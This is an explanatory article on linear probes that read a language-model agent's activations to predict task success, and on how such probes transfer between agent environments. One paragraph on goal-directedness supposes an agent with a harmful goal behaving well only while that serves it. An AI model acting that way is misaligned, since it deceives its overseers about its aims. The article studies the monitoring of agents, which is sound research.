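# Do probes that predict a language-model agent's success transfer between environments?

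## What a success probe is and why its transfer matters

A success probe is a small statistical classifier that predicts whether a language model will succeed at a task. It uses the numbers the model computes internally, while most other monitors use the text the model writes. Here the model is an agent, which means that it works over several steps, acts on an environment and reads what comes back. An environment is a setting, such as a code repository or a simulated shop, with its own tasks, permitted actions and test of success. Researchers usually train and test a success probe within a single environment, which doesn't show whether the probe works in a different one. Most of the direct evidence on that question dates from 2026.

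### One run, from the first prompt to the verdict

SWE-bench Verified is a collection of real software bugs that researchers use to test coding agents. In one of them, the username rules in Django, a Python framework for building websites, wrongly accept a name that ends in a line break. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reproduces the original fix. Two classes in one file, one for ASCII names and one for Unicode names, contain the same faulty pattern, and the fix changes the end of the pattern in both.

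Suppose an agent attempts this task. Its first prompt contains the bug report. In step 1 the agent writes a search command, and the environment returns a list of files. In step 2 it opens the right file. In step 3 it repairs the ASCII class and runs its own quick check, which passes. In step 4 it finds the Unicode class and repairs that too, and in step 5 it submits. The whole attempt is one run. The benchmark's tests run only after the submission, and the agent never sees them. If they cover both classes, the code would fail them after step 3 but pass them after step 4.

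A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes each token through a stack of layers, producing activations at every layer. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream, the vector that connects these layers. Each layer takes its input from the stream and adds its output back, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the token's initial encoding and the outputs of all earlier layers. These vectors are the activations that most success probes read.

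An agent produces many activations during a run. *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents* (Silva, Tu and Monperrus, 2026) recorded those of two open-weight models working on software bugs. The median run took 52 steps and about 36,000 tokens, and saving only every fifth token still produced 22.4 million vectors in total, each with 2,048 numbers. In the Django run, many activations therefore already exist at the end of step 3, when the work is half done and no test has returned a result. Some of them may contain information about the missed class. A success probe is meant to detect such information, though researchers differ on whether it should predict the current state of the work or the outcome of the whole run, and on which token and layer it should read.

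### The linear probe

Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced the tool for image classifiers. They compared probes to thermometers placed at many points in a network: each one takes a reading and leaves the network as it was. For a prediction with two possible outcomes, the formula is

p = sigmoid(w·h + b)

Here h is the activation vector at one token and one layer. The vector w holds one weight for each number in h, and w·h is the sum of each number times its weight. Adding the number b shifts this sum up or down to give the total z. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), maps z to a number between 0 and 1, so p can serve as a probability of success. For example, if h = (2, −1, 0.5), w = (0.8, 0.3, −0.4) and b = −0.5, then w·h is 1.6 − 0.3 − 0.2 = 1.1, z is 0.6, and p is about 0.65.

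Training finds the w and b that give high values of p to labelled successes and low values to labelled failures. The language model does not change. If h has 2,048 numbers, the probe has 2,049, which are the 2,048 in w plus b. The vector w is a direction in activation space, called the success direction. Moving h along w raises the predicted chance of success, and moving h at right angles to w does not change it. A transfer test checks whether a success direction found in one environment also separates success from failure in another.

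The probe is restricted to a weighted sum because a linear probe measures how much of the information is ready for use, although a larger classifier could find more. Alain and Bengio illustrate this with a picture of a lion. The raw image file, printed as a page of code, contains at least as much information as the picture, but a person can recognise the lion quickly only from the picture. The restriction also suits the architecture because, according to Elhage and colleagues, each layer reads from the residual stream by a linear operation. Information that a linear probe can extract is therefore in a form that later layers could extract too, though this does not show that they do.

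Other papers use the same formula with small variations. *From Actions to Understanding* (2026) applies it to an agent's residual stream at the last token of each time step, with success and failure as the two classes. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) applies it to models that answer single questions rather than to agents. The experimenters copied an activation from a model's written-out reasoning into a run where the model had to answer immediately, and the probe predicted whether this would recover the answer.

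### Scoring a probe by counting pairs

That second experiment also shows why plain accuracy is a poor score. For one of its models, Llama 3.1 8B, only 17% of the transplants worked on average, so a classifier that always predicted failure would be right 83% of the time without learning anything. Agent benchmarks can be just as unbalanced, with mostly successes or mostly failures.

The usual remedy is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. If every successful run is paired with every failed run, the AUROC is the share of pairs in which the success has the higher score, with a tie counting as half. For example, if a probe gives three successful runs the scores 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and two failed runs 0.5 and 0.2, there are six pairs. The successes at 0.9 and 0.6 each score higher than both failures, while the success at 0.4 scores higher only than the failure at 0.2.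 Five of the six pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 0.83.

Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.0. A value well below 0.5 means the probe ranks runs backwards, which can happen when it moves to a new environment. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, and changing b moves them all the same way without changing that order. A transferred probe can therefore rank runs well while its probabilities are all far too high.

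Counting pairs this way also has a weakness, because the two runs in a pair may come from different tasks. In *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026) suspected that failure predictors with reported AUROCs of 0.85 to 0.94 score well partly by telling hard tasks from easy ones. Anyone claiming that a probe transfers has to address this alternative explanation.

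### The environments that recur

Each task in SWE-bench Verified gives the agent a bug report and the repository from before the fix. Hidden tests check that the bug is gone and that nothing else has broken. There are 500 tasks, all in Python. SWE-bench Pro uses the same format but has longer tasks and covers more programming languages. Its public set has 731 tasks.

The labels in both Verified and Pro are imperfect. OpenAI audited 138 Verified tasks that one of its models did not solve reliably, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, often tests that reject correct repairs. It also found that every frontier model it tested could reproduce the original repair or details of the bug report for some tasks. OpenAI first recommended Pro instead, then withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which estimates that about 30% of Pro's tasks are broken.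 Some of Pro's tests are too strict, and others let incomplete repairs pass. A probe trained on such labels predicts whether code will pass the tests, which is not always the same as whether the code is correct.

Three of the recurring environments are simulated worlds that the agent explores through text:

- **TextCraft**, from *ADaPT* (2023), asks the agent to make an item from the game Minecraft. The agent gets a list of crafting recipes, some of them irrelevant, and often has to make the ingredients first.
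- **ALFWorld**, by Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues (2020), turns simulated household chores into text. It has six types of task, such as cleaning an object and putting it in a given place, and the agent may have to search drawers and cabinets to find the object.
- **ScienceWorld**, by Wang, Jansen and colleagues (2022), sets experiments at the level of elementary-school science, such as finding out whether an unknown material conducts electricity.

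WebShop is a mock shopping site with 1.18 million real products. The agent receives a request, such as one for a waterproof sneaker under 90 dollars, then searches, clicks and buys something. *WebShop* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2022) grades the purchase between 0 and 1 by how many of the requested features, options and price limits it meets, and counts only a full 1 as success. A shoe in the wrong colour is therefore a failure, as is an unrelated product.

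In tau2-bench, the agent works in customer service for a shop, an airline or a telephone company. It must follow company policy, use database tools and talk to a second language model that plays the customer. In the telephone tasks, the customer can also act, for instance by switching off airplane mode. In *τ²-Bench*, Barres, Dong and colleagues (2025) judge success on these tasks by checking whether the service works at the end. AppWorld is a set of nine imitation everyday apps, including versions of Amazon, Spotify and Venmo, which the agent operates by writing Python code. According to *Position: Agentic Evolution is the Path to Evolving LLMs* (2026), it has 750 tasks, and a typical one requires nine or ten different app functions.

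"Transfer between environments" can mean transfer between similar environments or between very different ones. Repairing a bug and buying sneakers share almost no vocabulary, and their success tests are also very different. TextCraft and ALFWorld are much more alike.

### Why test transfer at all

Success probes are useful in practice for monitoring agents, which fail often. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues cite failure rates between 41% and 86.7% across seven agent frameworks. The operator usually discovers a failure only after paying for the entire run. A probe could detect it earlier with little extra computation, since it only takes a weighted sum of numbers the model already computes. *Doomed from the Start* (Ruan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses such probes to stop runs early when they seem likely to fail. Its best result was in TextCraft, where it saved 60.2% of the generated tokens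 at a setting meant to let 90% of the eventual successes finish.

Ruan and colleagues had 800 labelled runs for each pairing of model and environment in their main experiments. A benchmark's success test produces such labels automatically. An agent that answers a company's letters has no such test, so somebody would have to judge its runs by hand. A probe that transferred could be used on that agent without labelling any of its runs. Ruan and colleagues did not test this. They calibrated separately in each environment, and they argue that the probe and its thresholds both need new labelled data when conditions change.

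Transfer may save less labelling than it first seems. In *Claim Laundering* (2026), a probe with only ten labelled episodes from agents operating phones was better than the agent model's own score at telling whether the last step had taken effect. The effect of one step is easier to label than the success of a whole run, but ten episodes is still a small number, and the paper favours labelled examples from the agent being monitored over mismatched synthetic ones. Even if a probe ranks runs well, someone still has to set the threshold for stopping them. Ruan and colleagues calculate that it takes about 299 successful runs to certify with 95% confidence that the stopping rule will let 99% of successful runs continue, however good the probe is. Transfer would help most where labels are hardest to get, but the shortage of labels also makes it hard to check that transfer has worked. Trust in a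 transferred probe would have to rest on earlier trials across many pairs of environments where labels do exist.

Transfer also matters because it could show how training leads a model to represent success. Developers train code models partly on feedback from compilers and test suites, as Silva and colleagues note, and this may push a model to represent whether its code works. A model trained on bug repair, shopping and mathematics together might form one internal estimate of how well a task is going and use it everywhere. It might equally form a separate estimate for each kind of work, such as whether the tests will pass or whether the basket matches the request. A probe trained and tested in the same environment could score equally well in either case, but testing a bug-repair probe on shopping runs could distinguish the two.

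The answer matters to people who ask whether such training produces general goals. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out that there is no established way to attribute goals to an agent, and that behaviour alone can mislead. An agent may keep failing because it lacks the skill to achieve a goal it does have, and one with a harmful goal may behave well for as long as that serves it. They therefore examined a model's internal representations as it navigated a grid, and decoded rough information about its position, the goal's location and its planned moves. A single measure of progress that worked across unrelated tasks would be more general than a map of one grid, and a model with a general goal might well need one. But a model could also have such a measure without a general goal, so finding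 one would not be enough to show that the model has such a goal.

A transfer test has to stay within one model. Elhage and colleagues explain that rotating the entire residual stream, together with the weights that read from it and write to it, would not change how the model behaves. A direction such as w therefore has no meaning outside the model it came from. The experimenter fits w and b on labelled runs in a source environment, freezes them, and applies them to the same model's activations in a target environment. The experimenter then needs to find out how far above 0.5 the resulting AUROC is, how close it comes to that of a probe trained in the target environment, and how both depend on the distance between the two environments.

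## How a success probe is built from agent runs

Two success probes for the same agent can measure quite different things, even though all success probes use the same formula. The difference comes mostly from how the experimenter defines success and when in the run the probe reads the activations.

### From stored runs to a fitted probe

The experimenter first lets the agent attempt many tasks, usually several times each, and stores the text of every run and whether it succeeded. The activations can be collected later. Ruan and colleagues fed each stored run back through the model to recompute the original activations. This replay has to be exact, so Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues used the stored token IDs instead of rebuilding the prompt from its messages. An experimenter can also easily read activations from the wrong position in the text. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for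 Localizing Reasoning Failures*, Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) probed models that solve mathematics problems in a single turn, and for about half of the attempts the vector stored for the final step came from an earlier step.

A training example is one activation vector with one label. Before fitting, the experimenter standardises the vectors: from each number in h they subtract its mean over the training data, then divide by its standard deviation. Otherwise the numbers that happen to be large would have an advantage, because they need only small weights to affect the prediction, and the fitting penalises large weights. It looks for the w and b that minimise

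½‖w‖² + C · (sum of the losses over all training examples)

The loss is −log p for a success and −log(1 − p) for a failure. A prediction of 0.65 gives a loss of 0.43 if the run succeeded and 1.05 if it failed. The penalty is ½‖w‖², half the sum of the squared weights, and a smaller C makes it count for more.

The penalty matters because a probe often has more weights than training examples. Di Cicco (2026), in *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, trained on about 355 tasks at a time, with vectors of 2,560 numbers. At that ratio, some set of weights w will almost always separate the training data perfectly, even if the labels are random. Di Cicco first compressed the vectors to the directions that hold 95% of their variation, then tried five values of C from 0.001 to 10. Ruan and colleagues set C to 1.

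All the runs of one task have to go into either the training data or the test data. Otherwise, the probe could learn to recognise a task that usually fails and get credit for predicting the failure of another attempt at it. Ruan and colleagues divided the tasks into groups and scored each group with a probe trained on the others. Putting runs of the same task in both sets can distort finer conclusions even when the overall score barely changes. When Subhnil and colleagues split the data by attempt instead of by problem, 97.6% of the test attempts shared a problem with the training data. The AUROC stayed between 0.81 and 0.82, but for the smaller of their two models, the estimated gap between the probe's miss rates for two types of failure rose from 0.037 to 0.085.

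The choice of layer can leak information from the test data in a similar way. Trying every layer on the test data and reporting the best one inflates the score. Di Cicco avoided this by choosing the layer using only the training data, separately for each of 50 random splits. The choice was unstable (layer 30 was chosen 16 times and layer 29 was chosen 13 times), but this mattered little because the scores of the eight layers examined differed by less than 0.01. A final check is to shuffle the labels and train again. When Silva and colleagues did this, their AUROCs fell to about 0.50, as they should if the original probes had found something real.

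### What the label makes the probe learn

The Django run from the previous section shows how far labels can disagree. Suppose the agent repairs both classes and the run succeeds. Suppose an experimenter also restarts the agent ten times from the end of each step and counts the successes. The counts below are invented for illustration.

| After step | Final outcome | Estimated chance of success | Current state |
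|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Searches for the file | Success | 0.5 | Fails the tests |
| 2. Opens the file | Success | 0.5 | Fails the tests |
| 3. Repairs the ASCII class | Success | 0.6 | Fails the tests |
| 4. Repairs the Unicode class | Success | 0.9 | Passes the tests |
| 5. Submits | Success | 1.0 | Passes the tests |

When the label is the final outcome, the vector from step 3 counts as a success even though the code is still wrong at that step. In another run, the agent might submit straight after the same repair, and a nearly identical vector would count as a failure. No probe can fit both labels, so its best prediction is the share of successes among such vectors. If seven out of ten runs that reach this state go on to succeed, the loss is smallest at p = 0.7. Subhnil and colleagues prove that, in general, the ideal predictor trained on final outcomes gives the average chance of success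 over all states that share an activation vector. If every step contributes an example, long runs count for more in this average than short ones.

Sampling continuations from a state gives an estimate of the agent's chance of success from that state. *From Actions to Understanding* does this for agents in ScienceWorld and ALFWorld, then converts the estimates into labels of success or failure. It leaves steps that fit both classes or neither unlabeled, which probably makes the remaining steps easier to classify than a full run would be.

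In theory, then, training on final outcomes leads to the same ideal probe as training on chances of success estimated from sampled continuations. A final outcome amounts to a single sampled continuation, so as an estimate of the chance it is right on average but very noisy. Eight continuations give a better estimate, but it is still typically off by about 0.18 if the true chance is 0.5. They also take a lot of compute, and with an agent the experimenter has to restore the environment to its earlier state before each one.

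Training details can change what a probe measures. Subhnil and colleagues trained one probe on final outcomes and another that labelled failed attempts with chances of success estimated by sampling. Some failed attempts were near misses, where the model could still have reached the right answer from every step they checked. In others, the model had a chance at the start but lost it partway through. At the end of the attempt, the outcome-trained probe tended to score these lost-chance attempts higher than the near misses. For the larger model, it scored 81% of the lost-chance attempts as more likely right than wrong, against 47% of the near misses. The other probe ranked the two groups the opposite way from the same activations. The probes also differed in training schedule, in how much each step counted, and in whether the score for a step could draw on later steps, so the labels may not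 be the only cause. Both were small transformers rather than linear probes. Still, a high score from an outcome-trained probe is poor evidence that a failing attempt could have been rescued.

Labels can also describe the current state of the code. Silva and colleagues ran the tests after every edit and labeled each vector with the result at that point, so their probe learns to detect whether the code currently works. They made similar labels for whether the code parses, whether fewer tests fail than at the start, and whether an edit has broken a test that used to pass. In a bug-repair benchmark, the code always fails before the first edit, so a probe could get part of its AUROC just by detecting that the agent has edited something.

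The current state is also an awkward label to use across environments. WebShop has no test suite, and the agent buys nothing until its last action, so the nearest equivalent label would be "failure" at every earlier step. The final outcome is the easiest label to use across unlike tasks because every environment has one. But a probe trained on it can score well by detecting anything that correlates with success, including how easy the task is.

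### Reading before the first generated token

The earliest useful reading comes at the end of the prompt, before the model has written anything. The vector is then the same for every attempt at a task, so the probe gives them all the same score and cannot distinguish good attempts from bad ones. It may still predict which tasks the model will solve. The two main studies of readings at this point used models that answer a question in one turn, not agents.

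In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) built probes for mathematics and programming problems, searching over layers and the last few prompt tokens, which are part of the fixed template that marks where the answer begins. Much of what these probes detect is visible in the question itself, since a classifier that saw only the question's words also predicted success. For mathematics, the main label was whether the most common of five sampled answers was correct. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH, a set of competition problems, the probe's AUROC was 0.845 and the word classifier's was 0.761. For programming problems from the benchmark LiveCodeBench, at least one of five programs had to be correct to count as success. With Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, the probe reached 0.91 and the word classifier 0.86.

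Some of the signal is also how difficult people find the problems. One of the datasets, from the American Mathematics Competitions (AMC), has difficulty ratings based on students' results. Probes trained to predict those ratings reached rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.87 with them, while probes trained to predict the model's own success rate on the same problems reached 0.40 to 0.64.

The study's most striking result concerns longer reasoning. GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, has low, medium and high reasoning settings. As the setting rises, the linear probe's average AUROC over three test sets falls from 0.78 to 0.70 to 0.64, although the model answers more questions correctly. A small neural network used as a probe scores 0.76 at the high setting. Lugoloobi and colleagues conclude that the signal is still present but has become less linear. The separate test sets make this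 less convincing:

| Test set | Problems | Linear, low | Linear, medium | Linear, high | Neural network, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 5,000 | 0.848 | 0.842 | 0.855 | 0.823 |
| GSM8K (school word problems) | 1,319 | 0.767 | 0.660 | 0.680 | 0.610 |
| AIME 2025 (invitational exam) | 30 | 0.731 | 0.600 | 0.375 | 0.858 |
| AMC (not in the average) | 2,975 | 0.793 | 0.735 | 0.691 | 0.691 |

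About four fifths of the fall in the average comes from AIME. At the high setting, the model solves 28 of the 30 AIME problems, so the AUROC there depends on where the probe ranks the two failures. The neural network beats the linear probe only on AIME, so its advantage comes entirely from those same two failures. On MATH, longer reasoning makes no difference.

The fall on AMC is better evidence, because that test set is large. The correlation with the model's success rate on AMC also drops, from 0.58 to 0.40, and there the neural network does much worse than the linear probe. A comparison between models also suggests that longer reasoning makes prediction harder. On MATH, the probe scored 0.74 for a version of Qwen2.5-7B trained to reason at length and 0.85 for the mathematics version, though the two differ in other ways. Longer reasoning therefore seems to make success harder to predict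 from the prompt on some problems, but there is little sign that a nonlinear probe recovers the signal. One plausible reason is that more of the outcome is decided after the probe takes its reading. If so, the problem should be worse for an agent, which still has dozens of steps to take.

Di Cicco also read the probe at the last token of the prompt for code. Qwen3-4B-Instruct made a first attempt at each of 444 LiveCodeBench tasks, and 40.1% of the attempts passed. The probe predicted, with an AUROC of 0.881, which attempts would pass.

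Prompt length alone predicts success with an AUROC of 0.657, so the probe might only be measuring length. To correct for this, Di Cicco fitted a straight line predicting each of the 2,560 numbers in the activation vector from the number of prompt tokens, and kept only the remainders. A probe trained on these remainders still reached 0.842. Three nonlinear models given only the length did no better than 0.657, so a curved relation between length and success does not explain the result either.

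The correction accounts only for length. The tasks range from easy to hard, so a probe that could distinguish difficulty levels would also score well. The model could write at most 1,024 tokens per attempt, so some failures may be solutions that were cut off at the limit, and the probe may partly predict which tasks need a long program.

### Reading after each action

Ruan and colleagues took readings during the run, at the last token of each action. By then the agent has chosen its action, but the environment has not yet responded. Two attempts at the same task can now have different vectors, so the probe may be able to distinguish them.

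They tested Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-1.7B in both TextCraft and WebShop, for six pairings of model and environment. Each pairing had 800 runs, from 100 tasks with eight attempts each in TextCraft or 200 tasks with four attempts each in WebShop. They trained a separate probe for each pairing at each of the first six rounds, where a round is one action and the environment's reply. The probes predict failure instead of success, which only reverses the signs of w and b.

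In TextCraft, the probes for two of the models predict success after just one action, with an AUROC of 0.86 for Qwen-2.5-7B and 0.81 for Qwen3-1.7B. In WebShop, the probes need more rounds to become accurate. Qwen3-1.7B starts at 0.591, reaches 0.896 in round 3 and later exceeds 0.92, while Llama-3.2-3B stays near chance for the first two rounds. The paper's general claim that failure is predictable from the first round therefore fits TextCraft much better than WebShop. Scores from different rounds are also not strictly comparable, because each probe uses only the runs that are still going, and over a third of all runs end within two rounds.

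To save tokens, the experimenters stopped a run whenever its predicted risk of failure crossed a threshold. They set the thresholds on a fifth of the tasks, used another fifth to decide how strict each round should be, and tested on the rest. The table gives the percentage of generated tokens saved when the target was to let 90% of the runs that would have succeeded finish.

| Environment | Model | Can stop in any of six rounds | Can stop in one chosen round |
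|---|---|---|---|
| TextCraft | Qwen-2.5-7B | 60.2 | 40.1 |
| TextCraft | Llama-3.2-3B | 34.7 | 22.0 |
| TextCraft | Qwen3-1.7B | 47.3 | 29.9 |
| WebShop | Qwen-2.5-7B | 35.9 | 19.2 |
| WebShop | Llama-3.2-3B | 24.7 | 2.8 |
| WebShop | Qwen3-1.7B | 54.9 | 8.3 |

These savings come from a scorer that combined activations with simple features of the agent's behaviour, such as the probability the model gave to its own words, the number of tokens it wrote, and how often the environment had returned an error. Most of the savings seem to come from the activations. With a stricter target of 95%, a scorer using only activations saved about as much as the combined one. For Qwen3-1.7B in WebShop, it saved 41.6% of tokens, compared with 9.9% for a scorer using only the behavioural features. For Qwen-2.5-7B in TextCraft, the figures were 42.2% and 24.8%.

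The strength of this result depends on the quality of the behavioural baseline, which used only five features. In single-turn mathematics, Subhnil and colleagues built a stronger baseline from eleven features of the written reasoning. It reached AUROCs of 0.77 to 0.78, against 0.81 for their probe. That comparison used finished attempts, which contain far more text than is available after an agent's first action, but better features of early behaviour might close some of the gap for agents too. All the AUROCs from TextCraft and WebShop also mix runs of different tasks, and Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues found that early probes do little better than chance when comparing runs of the same task.

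Ruan and colleagues added ALFWorld as a stress test, with 477 runs per model. At the 90% target, the method saved 19.7% of tokens for Qwen-2.5-7B and only 4.3% for Qwen3-1.7B. They present this as a case of a weak signal, but the AUROCs were 0.815 and 0.764 respectively, and the first is about as high as Qwen3-1.7B's first-round score in TextCraft. A shortage of successes probably explains much of the poor saving. Qwen3-1.7B succeeded in 106 runs, so a fifth of the tasks would supply about 21 successes for setting the thresholds. Even if a rule stopped none of those 21, we could be 95% confident only that it lets through at least 87% of successes. With so little evidence, the method stops very few runs.

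The experimenters trained new probes on the WebShop runs, reusing only the training method and the layer chosen for each model. None of these results involves moving a probe from one environment to another. The paper calls Qwen3-1.7B in WebShop the "strongest transfer case", but "transfer" here means that the method worked well again in a second environment.

### Reading throughout the run

Silva and colleagues trained one probe per layer on all the positions they had recorded, from every stage of the run. Their 22.4 million vectors come from only 1,231 tasks, and neighbouring vectors in a run are similar and usually share a label. The number of tasks is therefore a better guide than the number of vectors to how much independent evidence there is.

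Their probes worked best in the middle of the network. For Laguna-XS.2 on SWE-bench Verified, the AUROC for predicting whether the code passes its tests was 0.59 at layer 1, 0.73 at layer 21 and 0.65 at layer 40, the last. The best layer varies by model, though. Ruan and colleagues chose layer 14 for Llama-3.2-3B but layer 28, the deepest they tried, for Qwen3-1.7B.

A single probe for all positions is also easier to transfer to another environment, because experimenters can apply it at any step of a new run. A probe for round 3 of TextCraft has no obvious counterpart in a 52-step bug repair, since the third action may come near the end of the TextCraft run but before any real work in the repair. However, the single probe has to use the same weights both while the agent is still searching for the right file and when it is about to submit.

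## How a transfer test is designed and scored

In a zero-shot test, w and b must come from the source environment, and so must the layer, the token position, the penalty, and the means and standard deviations used for standardising. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* chose the penalty by cross-validation on the source task, then refitted the probe on every source question before moving it. Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026), in *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, chose the layer using source data alone. Silva and colleagues report transferred scores at the best of five layers, which inflates the scores slightly if the best layer was chosen using target data.

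If the experimenter standardises h by subtracting the target's means instead of the source's, every z shifts by the same amount and the AUROC stays the same. Dividing by the target's standard deviations can change the AUROC, because it alters how much each number in h counts relative to the others. Neither step needs labels, but both need a batch of target runs, which an operator may not have at the start.

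### Reading a transfer matrix

An experimenter with several environments can test every probe in each one and put the scores in a transfer matrix, with one row per source environment and one column per target. The diagonal holds the native scores. The matrix below comes from Campos and colleagues and concerns single-turn programming, not agents. Qwen3-Coder-30B wrote programs for competition problems from LiveCodeBench and for practical tasks from BigCodeBench that use software libraries. A further prompt asked the model whether each program was correct, and a linear probe at the last token of that prompt predicted whether the program would pass its tests. The bottom row uses the model's probability of answering "Yes" instead of a probe.

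| Trained on | Tested on LiveCodeBench | Tested on BigCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench | 0.844 | 0.656 |
| BigCodeBench | 0.697 | 0.688 |
| No training (probability of "Yes") | 0.815 | 0.65 |

Scores are directly comparable only within a column, where the target is the same, because success may be easier to predict in one target than in another. The BigCodeBench probe scores slightly higher on LiveCodeBench (0.697) than on its own benchmark (0.688), but a native probe on LiveCodeBench reaches 0.844, which is 0.147 higher. The LiveCodeBench probe scores 0.656 on BigCodeBench, only 0.032 below the native probe there.

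Averaging all the scores in a larger transfer matrix can hide the fact that probes transfer well between some domains and poorly between others. In *How Transformers Reject Wrong Answers* (2026), probes moved between single-turn financial and medical questions had AUROCs of 0.80 to 0.96 at the final layer, while probes moved to or from transport questions had AUROCs of 0.52 to 0.74. This pattern appeared in all six models.

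The diagonal cells may also be tested differently from the others. *ActProbe* (2026) includes a matrix of task categories for a simulated robot, with a probe that reads the robot's actions instead of activations. The diagonal cells use tasks that appeared in training, while the other cells use new tasks. A drop in score from the diagonal to the other cells therefore reflects both the new category and the new tasks.

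### Distance and the choice of training data

Transfer tests for agents can be ordered roughly by how much changes between source and target.

| Distance | Example | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| New tasks in the same environment | Other bugs from SWE-bench Verified | Tools, format, kind of task and success test |
| New types of task | From cleaning objects to heating them in ALFWorld | Tools and format |
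| Another benchmark of the same kind | From SWE-bench Verified to SWE-bench Pro | The kind of work and, roughly, the success test |
| Another domain | From bug repair to WebShop | Little except the model |

The first row is the ordinary test of a native probe. At the third distance, Silva and colleagues' bug-repair probes lost only 0.04 to 0.09 AUROC when moved between Verified and Pro.

These labels are a rough guide. When Campos and colleagues changed only the programming language, on problems from the same set, their probes' scores fell by an average of 0.088 for Qwen3-Coder-30B but 0.166 for gpt-oss-20b. In *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026), probes trained on textbook-style medical questions scored an average of 0.095 lower on questions written in three other styles.

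Most transfers also change several things at once. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) moved probes between two sets of mathematics problems, GSM8K and MATH, and the probes' scores fell by between 0.040 and 0.270 in the six directions tested. But the models also ran with a different numerical precision and reply-length limit on each set, so the experiment can't show which change caused the drop. Two agent environments usually differ in many more ways.

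A probe can be trained on one environment or jointly on several. Joint training often transfers better because it makes the probe less likely to rely on the quirks of any one environment. But if the target is one of the training environments, a good score shows only that a single direction can predict success in all of them. To test transfer to a new environment, the experimenter leaves it out, trains on the rest, and repeats this for each environment in turn.

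The total number of training examples should stay the same as environments are added, because otherwise a probe trained on several environments may do better just by having more data. The training data should exclude both the target environment and its close relatives. If the target is SWE-bench Pro and the training data include SWE-bench Verified, the test still measures transfer between similar benchmarks, however many other environments are included.

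### What to compare a transferred score with

Suppose a probe trained on bug repair has an AUROC of 0.65 on shopping runs, and a native probe trained on shopping runs has 0.85. Since guessing gives 0.50, the transferred probe keeps

(0.65 − 0.50) / (0.85 − 0.50) = 0.15 / 0.35 = 43%

of the above-chance signal. Now suppose the experimenter trains another classifier on the same bug-repair runs, this time showing it only the text, and moves it in the same way. It scores 0.62. The probe beats it by only 0.03, so most of what transferred might have been available without looking inside the model. (The two could also be right about different pairs of runs. Combining them in one classifier would help to find out.)

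A gap of 0.03 may also be noise. With 100 successes and 100 failures, an AUROC near 0.65 has a standard error of about 0.04, although the standard error of the gap is smaller if the two classifiers' scores are strongly correlated. Campos and colleagues estimate the uncertainty by resampling whole problems, rather than single programs, 2,000 times and comparing the methods on each sample.

The percentage can be misleading when the native probe is barely better than chance. If the native score is 0.55 and the transferred score is 0.54, the transferred probe keeps 80% of the native probe's advantage over chance, but that advantage is only 0.05. The percentage can also exceed 100%, because the native probe may be poor if the target has few labelled runs.

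A probe can keep much of its signal when transferred and still do no better than an untrained score. In the matrix from Campos and colleagues, the LiveCodeBench probe keeps 83% of the signal on BigCodeBench, and the BigCodeBench probe keeps 57% on LiveCodeBench. But the model's own probability of "Yes" (bottom row), which needs no labelled programs, is about as good as the transferred probe on BigCodeBench and much better on LiveCodeBench (0.815 against 0.697). In *Auditing the Judge*, the judging model's probability of "Yes", also an untrained score, beat the transferred probe in five of the six directions.

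Another useful comparison is between the probe and an untrained score computed from the same inputs. *Gradient-Stable Attention Heads Signal LLM Correctness* (2026) describes a probe that reads how widely each part of a model spreads its attention. Its AUROC fell by 0.131 on new datasets, where a plain average of the same measurements did just as well, so training on the source data gave the probe no advantage there. For probes that read hidden states, the activations most success probes use, AUROC fell by 0.299.

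The distance between environments affects which baseline is hardest to beat. Few of the words a text classifier learned from bug reports will appear in a shopping request, so it may score near 0.5 and be easy to beat. Length and output probability are available in every environment. For probes on agent runs, Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues used a length baseline with three features: the position of the current token, the logarithm of that position, and the number of turns the agent has taken. They used it within one benchmark, but it could be transferred to another environment as a probe can. Any of these comparisons can also use within-task AUROC, which removes the effect of differences in difficulty between tasks.

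Silva and colleagues shuffled the labels one by one to check whether the procedure could produce a good score from meaningless labels. This check is fairly lenient because it leaves no consistent pattern to learn. *EVOKE* (2026) uses a stricter one for probes that predict the effects of an agent's actions in ALFWorld. Each type of action, such as putting a certain kind of object in a certain kind of container, got a random label and kept it in every game. Probes trained on these labels still reached a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on the two classes) of 57% to 67% in unseen games, where guessing gives 50%, because the same types of action came up again. A probe could appear to transfer between two agent environments for the same reason if their actions are similar.

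### Scores below 0.5

A probe with an AUROC of 0.2, unlike one with 0.5, has detected something related to success but with the wrong sign, and reversing its scores would give an AUROC of 0.8. This could happen if the probe had learned to recognise long runs, and long runs usually failed in the source but succeeded in the target. The experimenter would need labelled target runs to know that the scores should be reversed, so the 0.8 would not be a zero-shot result. Averaging AUROCs across targets can hide such a reversal, because 0.2 in one target and 0.8 in another average to 0.5.

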